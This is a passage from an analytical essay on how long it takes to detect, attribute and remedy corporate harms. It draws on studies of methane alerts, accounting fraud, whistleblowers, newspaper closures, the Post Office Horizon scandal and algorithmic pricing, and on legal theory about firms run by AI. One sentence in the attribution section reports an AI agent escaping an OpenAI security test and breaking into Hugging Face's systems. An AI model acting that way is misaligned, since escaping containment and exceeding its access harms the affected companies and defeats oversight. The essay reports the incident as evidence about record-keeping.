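The system also tests only what information can do by itself. UNEP publishes each leak 30 days after the alert, but it cannot fine anyone. The IEA guide suggests that governments and operators deal with the most urgent leaks within 30 days and the least urgent within 90, but these limits are not binding. The guide advises governments to give officials the legal power to make operators respond. The low response rate therefore shows that detection achieves little without such power, but it might achieve more if officials could demand an answer.

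A US programme could have tested this. Under a 2024 rule, certified outside monitors could report very large leaks, and operators had five days to start investigating. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a proposal in October to abolish the programme. It cited legal concerns and said operators already had other ways to get timely information about leaks.

The response rate rose about tenfold in a year, which suggests that governments and companies will not always ignore alerts. UNEP attributes the rise partly to closer contact with governments and to clearer alerts. But it also changed what it counts. Until 2025, UNEP sent a separate alert for every plume, so a leak that satellites detected on four days produced four alerts. It now groups the plumes from each source. New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026) explains that the response rate is now the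 share of sources in the alerts that had a response, measured over twelve months.

The alert team's figures work out to nearly four plumes per source. If each early response covered only one plume from a typical source, the new method alone could have raised the response rate almost fourfold. The rest of the increase would be a real two- or threefold improvement. Since then, the rate has risen only from 12 to 13 percent. UNEP wants countries to reach 80 percent by 2030, and ten already have.

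A randomized experiment gives another reason to doubt that information is enough. Lewis, Wang and Ravikumar (2025), in *Incentives and Information in Methane Leak Detection and Repair*, compared oil and gas sites whose operators were told how much methane was leaking with sites whose operators were not. At sites with large leaks, the information seemed to reduce emissions, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure. At sites with no measured leak, emissions rose when operators were informed, perhaps because the good news made them less careful.

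Methane detection is still incomplete because the satellites pick up only leaks of more than about 100 kilograms an hour. For smaller leaks, outsiders depend largely on companies' own measurements, and The Queenslander's *Gas industry urged to pull ’emergency brake’ on warming* (2026) reports that UNEP's voluntary reporting programme covers 43 percent of the world's oil and gas production.

### Frauds that came out after Arthur Andersen collapsed

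The result was very different for accounting fraud. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of false accounts. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen's other clients all had to find new auditors, whether or not they had committed fraud.

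Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used this event in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2024) to estimate how many frauds normally stay hidden. New auditors, investors and journalists had good reason to look hard at accounts that Andersen had approved. The three economists compared the share of former Andersen clients caught in fraud with the share of other companies caught in the same period.

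Suppose that a fraction f of companies in both groups are committing fraud. Let d be the chance of catching a fraud at an ordinary company and a the chance of catching one at a former Andersen client. The shares of companies caught are then f × d and f × a, and dividing one by the other removes the unknown f:

(f × d) / (f × a) = d / a

For example, if 2 percent of ordinary companies and 6 percent of former Andersen clients were caught, d/a would be one-third. If the extra scrutiny found every fraud, a would be 1 and the normal chance of detection would also be one-third. If it found only 80 percent of frauds, the normal chance would be 0.8 × 1/3, or about 27 percent. The ratio is therefore the highest the normal chance of detection could be.

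Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that roughly two-thirds or more of corporate frauds normally go undetected. They also estimate that about 10 percent of large listed American companies are committing securities fraud in any year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 14 percent.

The change of auditor mainly affected detection, and it brought many more frauds to light. With methane, earlier detection led to few remedies because somebody still had to repair the leak. With false accounts, exposure is most of the remedy, so a fraud that can go on for years undetected may effectively end the day somebody exposes it.

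The main weakness is the assumption that f was the same in both groups. If Andersen was a lax auditor that attracted dishonest clients, its former clients would have had more frauds to find, and the method would exaggerate how many stay hidden elsewhere. The economists looked for signs of this in the period before the collapse and concluded that Andersen's clients were not unusually prone to fraud. New auditors may also have been eager to blame their predecessor for doubtful decisions they would have let pass in their own work. However, the Enron scandal made people more suspicious of company accounts in general. If ordinary companies were also under more scrutiny than usual, the normal detection rate would be even lower than one-third.

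The study measures how many frauds come out but not how long each one lasts, so it doesn't show whether a typical fraud goes undetected for two years or ten.

### Who reveals fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales had earlier looked at who brings frauds to light. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* covers reported frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. For each case they looked for the person or organization that first raised the alarm. They set aside frauds that the company's own management or board had revealed. The figures changed somewhat between the 2007 working paper and the version published in 2010:

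| Who revealed the fraud | 2007 version | 2010 version |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19% | 17% |
| Industry regulators | 16% | 13% |
| Media | 14% | 13% |
| Auditors | 14% | 10% |
| SEC | 6% | 7% |

In both versions, employees come first of the five and the SEC comes last. Employees come across evidence at work, whereas the SEC has to know where to look. In an automated firm, most of that evidence would pass through AI agents instead of employees.

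The percentages cover only frauds that somebody revealed. If two-thirds of frauds stay hidden, the people best placed to reveal them may be quite different. An organization can also contribute more than its small share suggests. Fear of the SEC, for example, may persuade a company or an auditor to speak up.

Employees who report fraud usually suffer for it. In the cases with a named employee, 82 percent of the whistleblowers said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. It is therefore surprising that employees reveal as many frauds as they do.

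Rewards appear to bring more employees forward. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the US government and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. These lawsuits are especially relevant to health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The economists found no sign that the rewards had led to more frivolous lawsuits.

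But health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. For example, hospitals keep detailed bills, which may give employees better evidence. The sample also contains few health care frauds, so a handful of cases could change the percentage noticeably. In 2010 Congress created a similar reward for people who report securities violations to the SEC. They can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million.

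### When the local newspaper closes

Newspaper closures allow the opposite test because they remove one of the groups that notice misconduct. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter, 2022) studied factories and other facilities owned by listed American companies, comparing those in places that lost a newspaper with those elsewhere, before and after the closure. After a closure, recorded violations at local facilities rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent.

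Penalties rose much more than the number of violations, so the typical violation was probably more serious. Managers may take bigger risks when no reporter is likely to write about them. Violations may also last longer when nobody publicizes them, and so draw larger penalties. The second explanation would mean a longer correction latency, but the totals can't distinguish it from the first.

A local newspaper can affect both detection and mobilization. Its reporters may be the first outsiders to record a problem, and their stories may embarrass an agency into acting on one it already knew about. The study does not separate these effects.

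Its main weakness is that it can count only the violations that government agencies found. If agencies learn of some violations from newspapers, a closure would hide part of the increase in misconduct, and the true increase could be much larger than the recorded one. Suppose that misconduct rose by 12 percent and the share that agencies caught fell from 50 to 45 percent. Recorded violations would then rise by less than 1 percent, because 1.12 × 0.45 is 0.504, compared with 0.50 before.

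Heese and his co-authors tested for differences in the local economy, the local level of fraud and the companies themselves, and concluded that these did not explain the increase. Such differences were another possible explanation because newspapers may close in towns already in decline, where companies might break rules anyway.

### Whistleblowers and the speed of enforcement

A whistleblower can also help after detection, by telling investigators which documents to ask for and who made the decisions. Andrew Call, Gerald Martin, Nathan Sharp and Jaron Wilde tested this in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018). They matched records of employees' allegations, obtained from the US government, with enforcement actions over false accounts, then compared cases with and without a whistleblower.

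Regulators began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved. Penalties were also larger, by roughly $90 million for companies and more than $50 million for the employees responsible, and executives who went to prison received sentences about two years longer. In the four-stage scheme, the whistleblower shortened the time before enforcement, probably by making it easier to establish what had happened. But the remedy may not come any sooner if the investigation then takes longer, and SEC investigations of listed companies already average about three years.

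Nobody assigns whistleblowers to cases at random. An employee may be more likely to report a large and obvious fraud than a small and doubtful one, and regulators would probably act faster and punish more harshly in the large case anyway. Call and his co-authors controlled for many differences between the cases, but they could not measure everything an employee knew before deciding to speak. Their data also exclude tips that never led to an enforcement action. If regulators ignored many of those, a typical tip would have less benefit than a tip in a successful case.

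Encouraging more people to report may make investigations longer. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that stronger financial incentives for whistleblowers led to more lawsuits under the False Claims Act, but also to longer government investigations. The government joined a larger share of the lawsuits, and a larger share settled, so investigators do not seem to have spent the extra time on worthless claims. They may have had more cases that deserved their attention.

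## What theorists expect when firms are run by AI

Rewards for whistleblowers work only if a company has employees who might claim them. Legal scholars have been writing about companies without employees for forty years, but they have mostly asked who would own such a company and who would be liable for it, not how long it would take to correct the harm it caused. Drawing predictions about the four stages from their arguments therefore takes some inference.

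### Companies without people

In 1986 the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a "personless corporation", a story that Reyes (2021) retells. In the story, a company buys back all its own shares, so that nobody else owns it, and then replaces its workers and managers with computers. It can still own property, sign contracts and go to court. Dan-Cohen used the story to argue that a corporation is more than the people in it.

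American law may already allow something similar. A limited liability company (LLC) is a business whose members can write almost any rules for running it. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, argues that software can use an LLC to own property, make contracts and sue. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, describes Bayern's method, in which a person sets up two LLCs and writes rules that put a computer program in control of each. The person then makes each LLC a member of the other and withdraws from both. Each still has one member, so the legal provisions for companies with no members do not apply.

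LoPucki reserves the term "algorithmic entity" for a company whose decisions are all made by a program that its creator can no longer modify. Most automated firms would probably not meet that definition. Fagan (2026) points out in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that owners usually identify themselves because they want the profits.

In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, the business professor Jerry Davis (2026) expects an "algorithmic corporation" that has contractors but no employees. He starts from delivery and taxi apps, where software already hires, evaluates, pays and dismisses the workers. DoorDash, for example, has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees. Many people would still work for an algorithmic corporation, but each would see only a small part of what it did.

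The novelty of firms run by AI can be overstated. *Artificial Persons in the AI Age* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) asks whether the modern corporation is already an autonomous system. Companies staffed by people can also fail to act on a known danger, as General Motors did with its ignition switch.

### Detection

Employees have revealed a good share of the known frauds at large American companies, and an automated firm would have few employees. The remaining staff might also understand less of what was going on. If they no longer do the daily work, they may not recognize a theft or a broken safety rule. *AIs as Whistleblowers* makes this argument about companies that develop AI, where AI systems are taking over the research.

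People harmed by a company's algorithms may not notice the harm. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a complaint that Facebook's tools let employers show job advertisements only to men. A woman who never saw the advertisement could not know that she had missed it. Companies can also keep their algorithms from outsiders as trade secrets. Katyal proposes better legal protection for whistleblowers, but this would help less at a firm with few human employees who could report wrongdoing.

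AI systems might do the reporting themselves, and unlike human whistleblowers, they have no careers to lose. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that companies train their AI agents to report misconduct they come across while doing other work. For example, an agent working on a company's software might find that an outside account has access to unreleased AI models. If it traced the access to the employee who gave it the task, and found that he had also switched off the security alerts, it would report him through a special channel without telling him.

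Such a report would end the detection stage only if it reached someone outside the company. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, propose that a report normally go first to the company's compliance office, then to an independent auditor if the office fails to deal with it, and then to a regulator. In urgent cases the machine could skip the compliance office. If a company set up reporting only to its compliance office, the main effect might be to lengthen the time during which only the company knew about the harm.

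Both proposals acknowledge that companies have little reason to install the higher levels of reporting. *AIs as Whistleblowers* suggests that governments may have to require them, as some already require whistleblowing policies for human staff. Slavkovik and her co-authors add that European law protects whistleblowers but may not protect an engineer who builds a machine to report wrongdoing.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a firm's agents check a million transactions a year, ten of which involve serious wrongdoing. If the agents catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag one honest transaction in a thousand, they will file about 1,009 reports, of which fewer than 1 percent will be correct. Someone would have to read every report or rely on another program to screen out most of them.

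A human workforce also provides many separate chances for a problem to be reported. If 200 employees know about a problem and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 98 percent. If 200 copies of the same AI model know about it and all make the same choice, the chance is still 2 percent. Real employees are not fully independent, since they share a boss and often the same mistaken assumptions, but a firm that runs on one model has a single point of failure that a human workforce does not. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) recommends for similar reasons that the system proposing an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it.

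### Attribution

When an AI product hurts someone, the company that sold it may have built very little of it. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, describe supply chains in which one company provides the computers, another the data and a third the model, while others adjust the model and build the app. Each company can blame the others, and tracing a fault back through the chain is technically hard because one system's output may become another's training data, and different inputs can produce the same wrong answer.

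Finding the source of a harm does not always settle who is legally responsible. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who gives a team of AI agents initial instructions and leaves them to run the company. The agents are not legal persons, and if they break the law, a court may struggle to hold the founder liable for acts she did not order. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws depend on intent, which is difficult to apply to an AI system. Some owners may also hide on purpose. Fagan describes programs that people could design to be untraceable, so that nobody has to pay tax on what the programs earn.

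On the other hand, software can leave much better records than people do. A complete version history would have shown at once that GM had changed its ignition switch. DeBardeleben recounts a case from July 2026 in which an AI agent escaped from an OpenAI security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 of the agent's actions. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own logs, while most injured people would have to get the records from the firm that harmed them.

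The EU's new product liability law makes this easier. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985, and member states must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the 1985 rules, it was unclear whether software counted as a product. It now does, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet, as Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, sets out. An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive gives her several kinds of help:

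- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it has.
- The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it.
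- If the case is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a man with diabetes falls into a coma after an app recommends too much insulin. He cannot explain the app's mistake, and perhaps the developer cannot either. If the developer refuses to hand over its records, the court will presume that the app was defective. If it hands over a model that no expert can interpret, he can still win by showing that the app was probably defective and that the defect probably caused the overdose, unless the developer proves otherwise.

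The directive also addresses some of the blame-shifting that Hopkins and colleagues describe. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. If the defect came from a later update under the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the product was safe when sold.

However, the directive covers only death and injury, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. It would not help the woman who never saw the job advertisement, or a driver whose app pays him less than the driver next to him. LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025) reports that the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability. The new directive also provides for compensation, not for changes to the product, so it may contribute more to an effective remedy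 through disclosure. Disclosure in one farmer's lawsuit led Robert Bilott to PFOA, and a disclosure order from a European court could likewise uncover a defect that affects thousands of people.

### Mobilization

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect less pressure on automated firms even after somebody proves the harm. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, boycott and strike, and partly because institutions cannot run without them. About 60 percent of US GDP goes to paying for labor. A company needs enough workers willing to turn up. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and even a dictator's police can refuse an order.

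If AI does the work, companies depend less on people's cooperation. A strike costs a company little if it can replace the strikers with software, and an industry that decent people refuse to work in can still find competent AI workers. People who lose their wages also have less money to withhold in a boycott. Kulveit and his co-authors expect something similar to happen to governments. They compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to a state funded by oil, which has less need to please its citizens.

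The paper argues that the government's ability to restrain companies and voters' ability to restrain the government could fail together, because a rich company can use its money to influence politics. A remedy for one problem may also make another worse. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they become more dependent on a state that depends less on them.

The best reply is that strikes had little to do with mobilization in the five case histories. A newspaper story pushed Grünenthal to withdraw thalidomide, a television documentary moved the British government to act on asbestos, and a farmer's lawyer sued DuPont. Davis makes a similar point about governments, which write the rules companies depend on. They can give contractors employees' rights, limit the use of personal data to set prices, and require every company to have human owners and directors.

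Kulveit and his co-authors could answer that newspapers and courts have influence only while governments need public support. That may be true in the long run, but governments would stop needing that support only if AI replaced labor across most of the economy. A single automated firm in a country of working taxpayers would face the same voters and judges as any other company. The comparison with oil states also has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily.

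Replacing workers with AI might do more to delay the earlier stages. Irving Selikoff needed a union's records to prove how badly asbestos harmed insulation workers, and an automated firm would have no union to keep such records.

AI could also make campaigning easier by helping injured people find one another and write their complaints. But the company could use AI too, and probably more of it. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* notes that many agencies already lack the resources to hold offenders to account. More complaints, and more company replies to each one, would not help unless agencies could also review them faster.

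### Enforcement

LoPucki is the most pessimistic about enforcement, the final stage. A company can incorporate almost anywhere, do business almost anywhere else, and keep the company law of the place where it incorporated. Governments compete for incorporation fees, which supply about a quarter of Delaware's budget, according to Davis. If one country banned companies without human controllers, they could quickly move to another. They could also hide who or what controlled them. In 2018 LoPucki saw little chance that Congress would make companies name their owners to the government. Congress passed such a requirement in 2021, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

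LoPucki also calls algorithmic entities "impossible to punish", because they have no bodies and need not fear capture. DeBardeleben reaches a milder conclusion about AI systems in ordinary organizations. Employees deciding whether to obey a court order know they could lose their jobs or go to prison if they ignore it. An AI system has nothing comparable at stake, so the threat of liability can influence it only through the people who set it up, and not at all if those people have gone.

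But an effective remedy has to stop the harm, which does not always require punishment. A company that incorporates abroad must still follow local safety law where it sells. A court can order banks to freeze its accounts, app stores to remove its product and hosting companies to shut down its servers. Bayern's example of a business that software could run is a chain of vending machines, which people would have to install and refill. Fagan suggests giving an ownerless program to the first person who gains access to it and takes control, with a bounty if the program is not worth having. A court could then take action against the new owner.

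Speed may be a bigger problem than escape. A firm that changed its software every week would release more than 150 versions during a typical three-year SEC investigation, and could argue that the evidence concerned a product it no longer sold.

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI to help with compliance and regulation. Software could test products, watch for incidents, and write and submit the reports that regulators require. If regulators had AI too, a company's system could query the regulator's system about whether a planned change was legal and get an answer almost at once. Regulators could also draft many versions of a rule and compare their effects before choosing one. This might shorten some long delays. By one official estimate, the average US federal environmental impact statement took 1,675 days to complete.

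The law professor Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, expects AI to bring the cost of compliance close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier think more of the cost will remain, because a rule may require people to do the testing or impose a six-month wait that software cannot shorten. They also distinguish the cost of paperwork from the cost of redesigning a product. The asbestos companies resisted for decades because they stood to lose their main product, and cheaper paperwork would not have changed that.

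O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some AI rules take effect only when software can handle most of the compliance work. In their example, a restriction on exporting dangerous AI models would begin one month after the US government found an automated test that could identify such models. The test would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 percent each, and could cost no more than $10,000 per model. Waiting for the test would spare small companies a heavy burden, but O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous models might appear before the test exists. In that case, the wait would lengthen the enforcement stage.

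A firm's AI could also refuse to break the law. *Law-following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws even when their users want something else. At a company run by such agents, a court order might take effect as soon as the agents received it. How well the order worked would depend largely on whether they followed its spirit as well as its wording, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* treats how to achieve this as an open question.

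### What would count against these predictions

Some of these predictions depend on how the firm changes, and others on what governments do. The two about enforcement depend mainly on whether firms or regulators adopt AI first. LoPucki's worries become more plausible if firms automate while regulators still read documents by hand. O'Keefe and Frazier's prediction becomes the more likely one if regulators can check a firm's systems directly before it automates fully.

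| Stage | Prediction | Depends on | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | With fewer employees, outsiders learn of harm later | The firm | Outsiders learn of harm as quickly after firms automate as they did before |
| Detection | AI agents that can report misconduct bring it to light sooner | The firm | Agents miss cases that investigators later confirm, or false alarms bury the real ones |
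| Attribution | Harm is harder to trace when several companies supply the AI | The firm | Investigators trace it as quickly as harm from a single company's product |
| Attribution | Disclosure and presumptions establish the cause sooner | Courts and lawmakers | Software cases take as long under the new EU rules as similar cases elsewhere |
| Mobilization | Pressure weakens as firms and governments need fewer workers | The firm and the government | Governments act on proven harms as quickly in highly automated economies as in others |
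| Mobilization | Governments can still act through ordinary law | The regulator | Proven harms wait longer for formal action when the firm is automated |
| Enforcement | Firms change or move faster than courts can act | Who adopts AI first | Orders stop the harm as quickly at automated firms, even where regulators do not use AI |
| Enforcement | Automated compliance brings remedies into force sooner | Who adopts AI first | Orders take as long as before, although both sides use AI |

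Most of these tests compare automated firms with other firms, and the first firms to automate will not be typical. Many will probably sell software or financial services, which leave better records than factory work does. Their harms could be easier to trace for that reason alone.

Detection is the hardest stage to test because misconduct that has not yet been detected can look like good behavior. If reports of misconduct fell by half after a group of firms automated, the firms might have become more honest, or they might have lost the people who used to report them. Auditing a random sample of automated firms would help distinguish the two, because it would find some unreported misconduct.

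## Automated systems already in use

No large company is an automated firm yet, so the closest evidence comes from ordinary companies that let software make one kind of decision. Software kept post office branch accounts in one well-documented case, recommended apartment rents in another, and set gasoline prices in a third. Researchers have also studied public databases of harm from AI, which cover thousands of incidents in much less detail.

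### The Post Office's Horizon software

Self-employed subpostmasters manage most branches of Britain's state-owned Post Office. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system from the Japanese company Fujitsu that calculated, sometimes wrongly, how much cash each branch should hold. When a branch had less cash than Horizon's figure, the Post Office told the subpostmaster to pay the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* dates the wrongful convictions from 1999 to 2015. Courts convicted more than 900 people, and the Post Office brought about 700 of the cases itself, since English law allows private prosecutions.

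The subpostmasters knew early that something was wrong, but each saw only their own branch. Many remember Post Office helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. In 2004 Jason Coyne, a computer expert who examined Horizon for a lawsuit between the Post Office and a subpostmaster, reported that the system was defective. The Post Office settled that case, and few people heard about the report. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. Detection therefore took five years if it ended with Coyne's report, or ten if it required a public one.

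### How trust in the records reversed attribution

Horizon's records made it appear that money was missing and that the subpostmaster was responsible. Unlike an unexplained illness, the harm seemed to come with its own explanation. Post Office investigators looked for a thief instead of a software fault, and some subpostmasters assumed that they had made a mistake.

The law strengthened the assumption that the computer was right. Prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record once had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended dropping this rule, partly because it thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Parliament repealed the rule in 1999, as Horizon reached Post Office branches. Courts then presumed that a computer was working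 unless there was evidence otherwise. Horizon's errors were often not obvious, and the evidence of them was in Fujitsu's error logs, which subpostmasters could not see. In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption.

Convictions then made Horizon look more reliable. Some subpostmasters had signed accounts they knew did not balance, because otherwise they could not open the next day. They pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who had blamed Horizon for her branch's losses, and a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. A Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the verdict would discourage other defendants from blaming Horizon.

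Even very reliable software can lead to many false accusations. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month and the software creates a false shortfall once in 10,000 times. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest managers cause another 12, half of the managers under suspicion are innocent, although the software is right 99.99 percent of the time. To judge whether a shortfall is real, an investigator has to compare the rate of software errors with the rate of theft. The Post Office did not do this and took the rising number of shortfalls as a sign that Horizon had exposed dishonesty.

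### From the 2019 judgment to the 2024 law

Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in 2003 after refusing to pay for shortfalls, led a group of subpostmasters who sued the Post Office in 2016. The group grew to 555 people, and their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's error logs, which had thousands of entries. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls and had done so in some branches. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. The judgment completed the attribution stage, 15 years after Coyne's report.

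The remedy is harder to date. In 2013 a lawyer warned the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had not told courts about bugs he knew of, and the prosecutions largely stopped over the next two years. If the prosecutions were most of the harm, then most of the harm ended in 2015, four years before the court established the cause. But the people who had been convicted kept losing jobs and failing to get insurance because of their criminal records, and they had no remedy until their convictions were quashed.

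Courts overturned the subpostmasters' convictions case by case, and had cleared fewer than 100 by the end of 2023. In January 2024 the broadcaster ITV showed a drama about them, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the public fervour that followed. Within ten days of the first episode the prime minister had promised a law, and in May Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once. Ministers accepted that the law might also clear some people who had stolen money. The 2019 judgment had already given the government all the evidence that the drama presented, so most of the four-year delay after the judgment came from the case-by-case procedure and a lack of political pressure to replace it.

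The government set up a public inquiry in September 2020, according to a ministerial statement (Thomas, 2025). The inquiry held 226 days of hearings and heard 298 witnesses, according to the law firm HJA's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) published the first volume of its findings, on the human impact and compensation, in July 2025. The chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office kept maintaining that its data were accurate. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, he attributed the suffering to "misplaced reliance upon the dependability and accuracy of Horizon".

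Holding people responsible is taking longer still. *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (2025), on the legal blog obiterj, explains that the inquiry must let anyone it plans to criticize reply first. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the benefits department had still not finished reviewing about 100 of its own prosecutions. At the end of November 2026, headlines on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* reported that police had 15 suspects. The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025) quotes the inquiry's finding that a significant share of the subpostmasters who died after the inquiry began had not received full compensation.

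### RealPage and apartment rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends a rent for each of a landlord's apartments. Until recently, the software used private data on rents and vacancies from competing landlords. A landlord deciding alone might cut the rent on an empty apartment for fear that tenants would go elsewhere. Landlords have less reason to fear this if their neighbours follow recommendations from the same software.

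RealPage openly advertised that landlords who used its rent-pricing software could earn more than the rest of the market, but tenants could not see what rent they would have paid without it. The news organization ProPublica published an investigation of the software in October 2022, and the first renters sued within days. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, counts about 50 large apartment owners and operators among the defendants in the suits that followed.

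The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024. In November 2025 the company agreed to a settlement with the department. Under the settlement, RealPage's software would no longer use competitors' private data to set current rents, and any private data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. The company also agreed to remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and to accept a monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine to the department.

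In October 2026, a court approved landlords' settlements with renters. The settlements total $359,925,000, and the defendants also agreed to change their business practices, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Brown (2026), in *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*, reports that two landlords in Washington, D.C., agreed to pay $1.4 million and change how they set rents. The property company LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. New York State passed a law in 2025 against landlords using such software to coordinate rents.

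By these dates, the RealPage correction was fairly quick, but the date of first harm is little more than a guess. The renters' settlement covers leases from 18 October 2018, exactly four years before the first lawsuit, because four years is the usual time limit for antitrust damages. RealPage had been selling rent-setting software since the early 2000s, so detection may have taken closer to twenty years than four.

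There was also no verdict on the cause. According to Angeion Group's site, the court has not decided who is right. In December 2024 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing algorithms cost tenants in the affected apartments about $70 a month on average, and $3.8 billion in total in 2023. In an academic study, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated the extra cost at about $25 a month. If the government's estimate is right, the renters' settlements total less than a tenth of the 2023 losses. A settlement can bring a remedy sooner because no one has to prove the cause, but it also leaves the next case with no finding to build on.

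### Gasoline prices in Germany

RealPage's programs used data that competitors had shared, but pricing software at German gas stations raised prices without any known sharing of private data. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu measured the increase in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first circulated in 2020 and published in 2024. They had a nearly complete record of prices because German stations have had to report every price change to a government unit since 2013.

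The record did not show which stations used the software, which became widely available in 2017. The researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival's change. If at least two of these measures jumped at about the same time, they classified the station as an adopter.

Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could mislead, because a station might buy it when its profits were about to rise anyway. The economists therefore used the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted as a proxy for a decision by the brand's headquarters. Such a decision makes a given station more likely to adopt, but should have little to do with local conditions there.

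In the 2020 version, adopting the software raised a station's margin, the difference between its price and the wholesale cost, by about 9 percent on average. Stations with no competitor nearby gained nothing. This suggests that better demand prediction alone does not explain the increase, since it would have helped those stations too. In places with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but they rose by 28 percent if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with each program gradually learning that the other would match any price cut.

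The classification is indirect, and some of the "adopters" may have changed their pricing for other reasons. But such errors would usually shrink the measured effect, and they would not easily explain why the effect appeared only where both competitors had adopted.

No driver could have detected this. If the margin is 8 cents a litre, a 28 percent increase adds about €1.10 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank, less than the ordinary price changes during a day. Detection took about two years, from the rise in margins in 2018 to the first version of the paper, because the law had already made the prices public. RealPage's data were private, and outsiders took at least four years to notice.

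No order or fine over the stations' software seems to have followed. European competition law forbids companies to agree on prices, and it is unclear whether it counts as an agreement when two programs learn to stop undercutting each other. So the economists may have found the cause of the higher prices without finding anyone who broke the law. Mobilization cannot easily begin until legislators or courts settle whether such pricing is legal.

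### What happens after an AI incident

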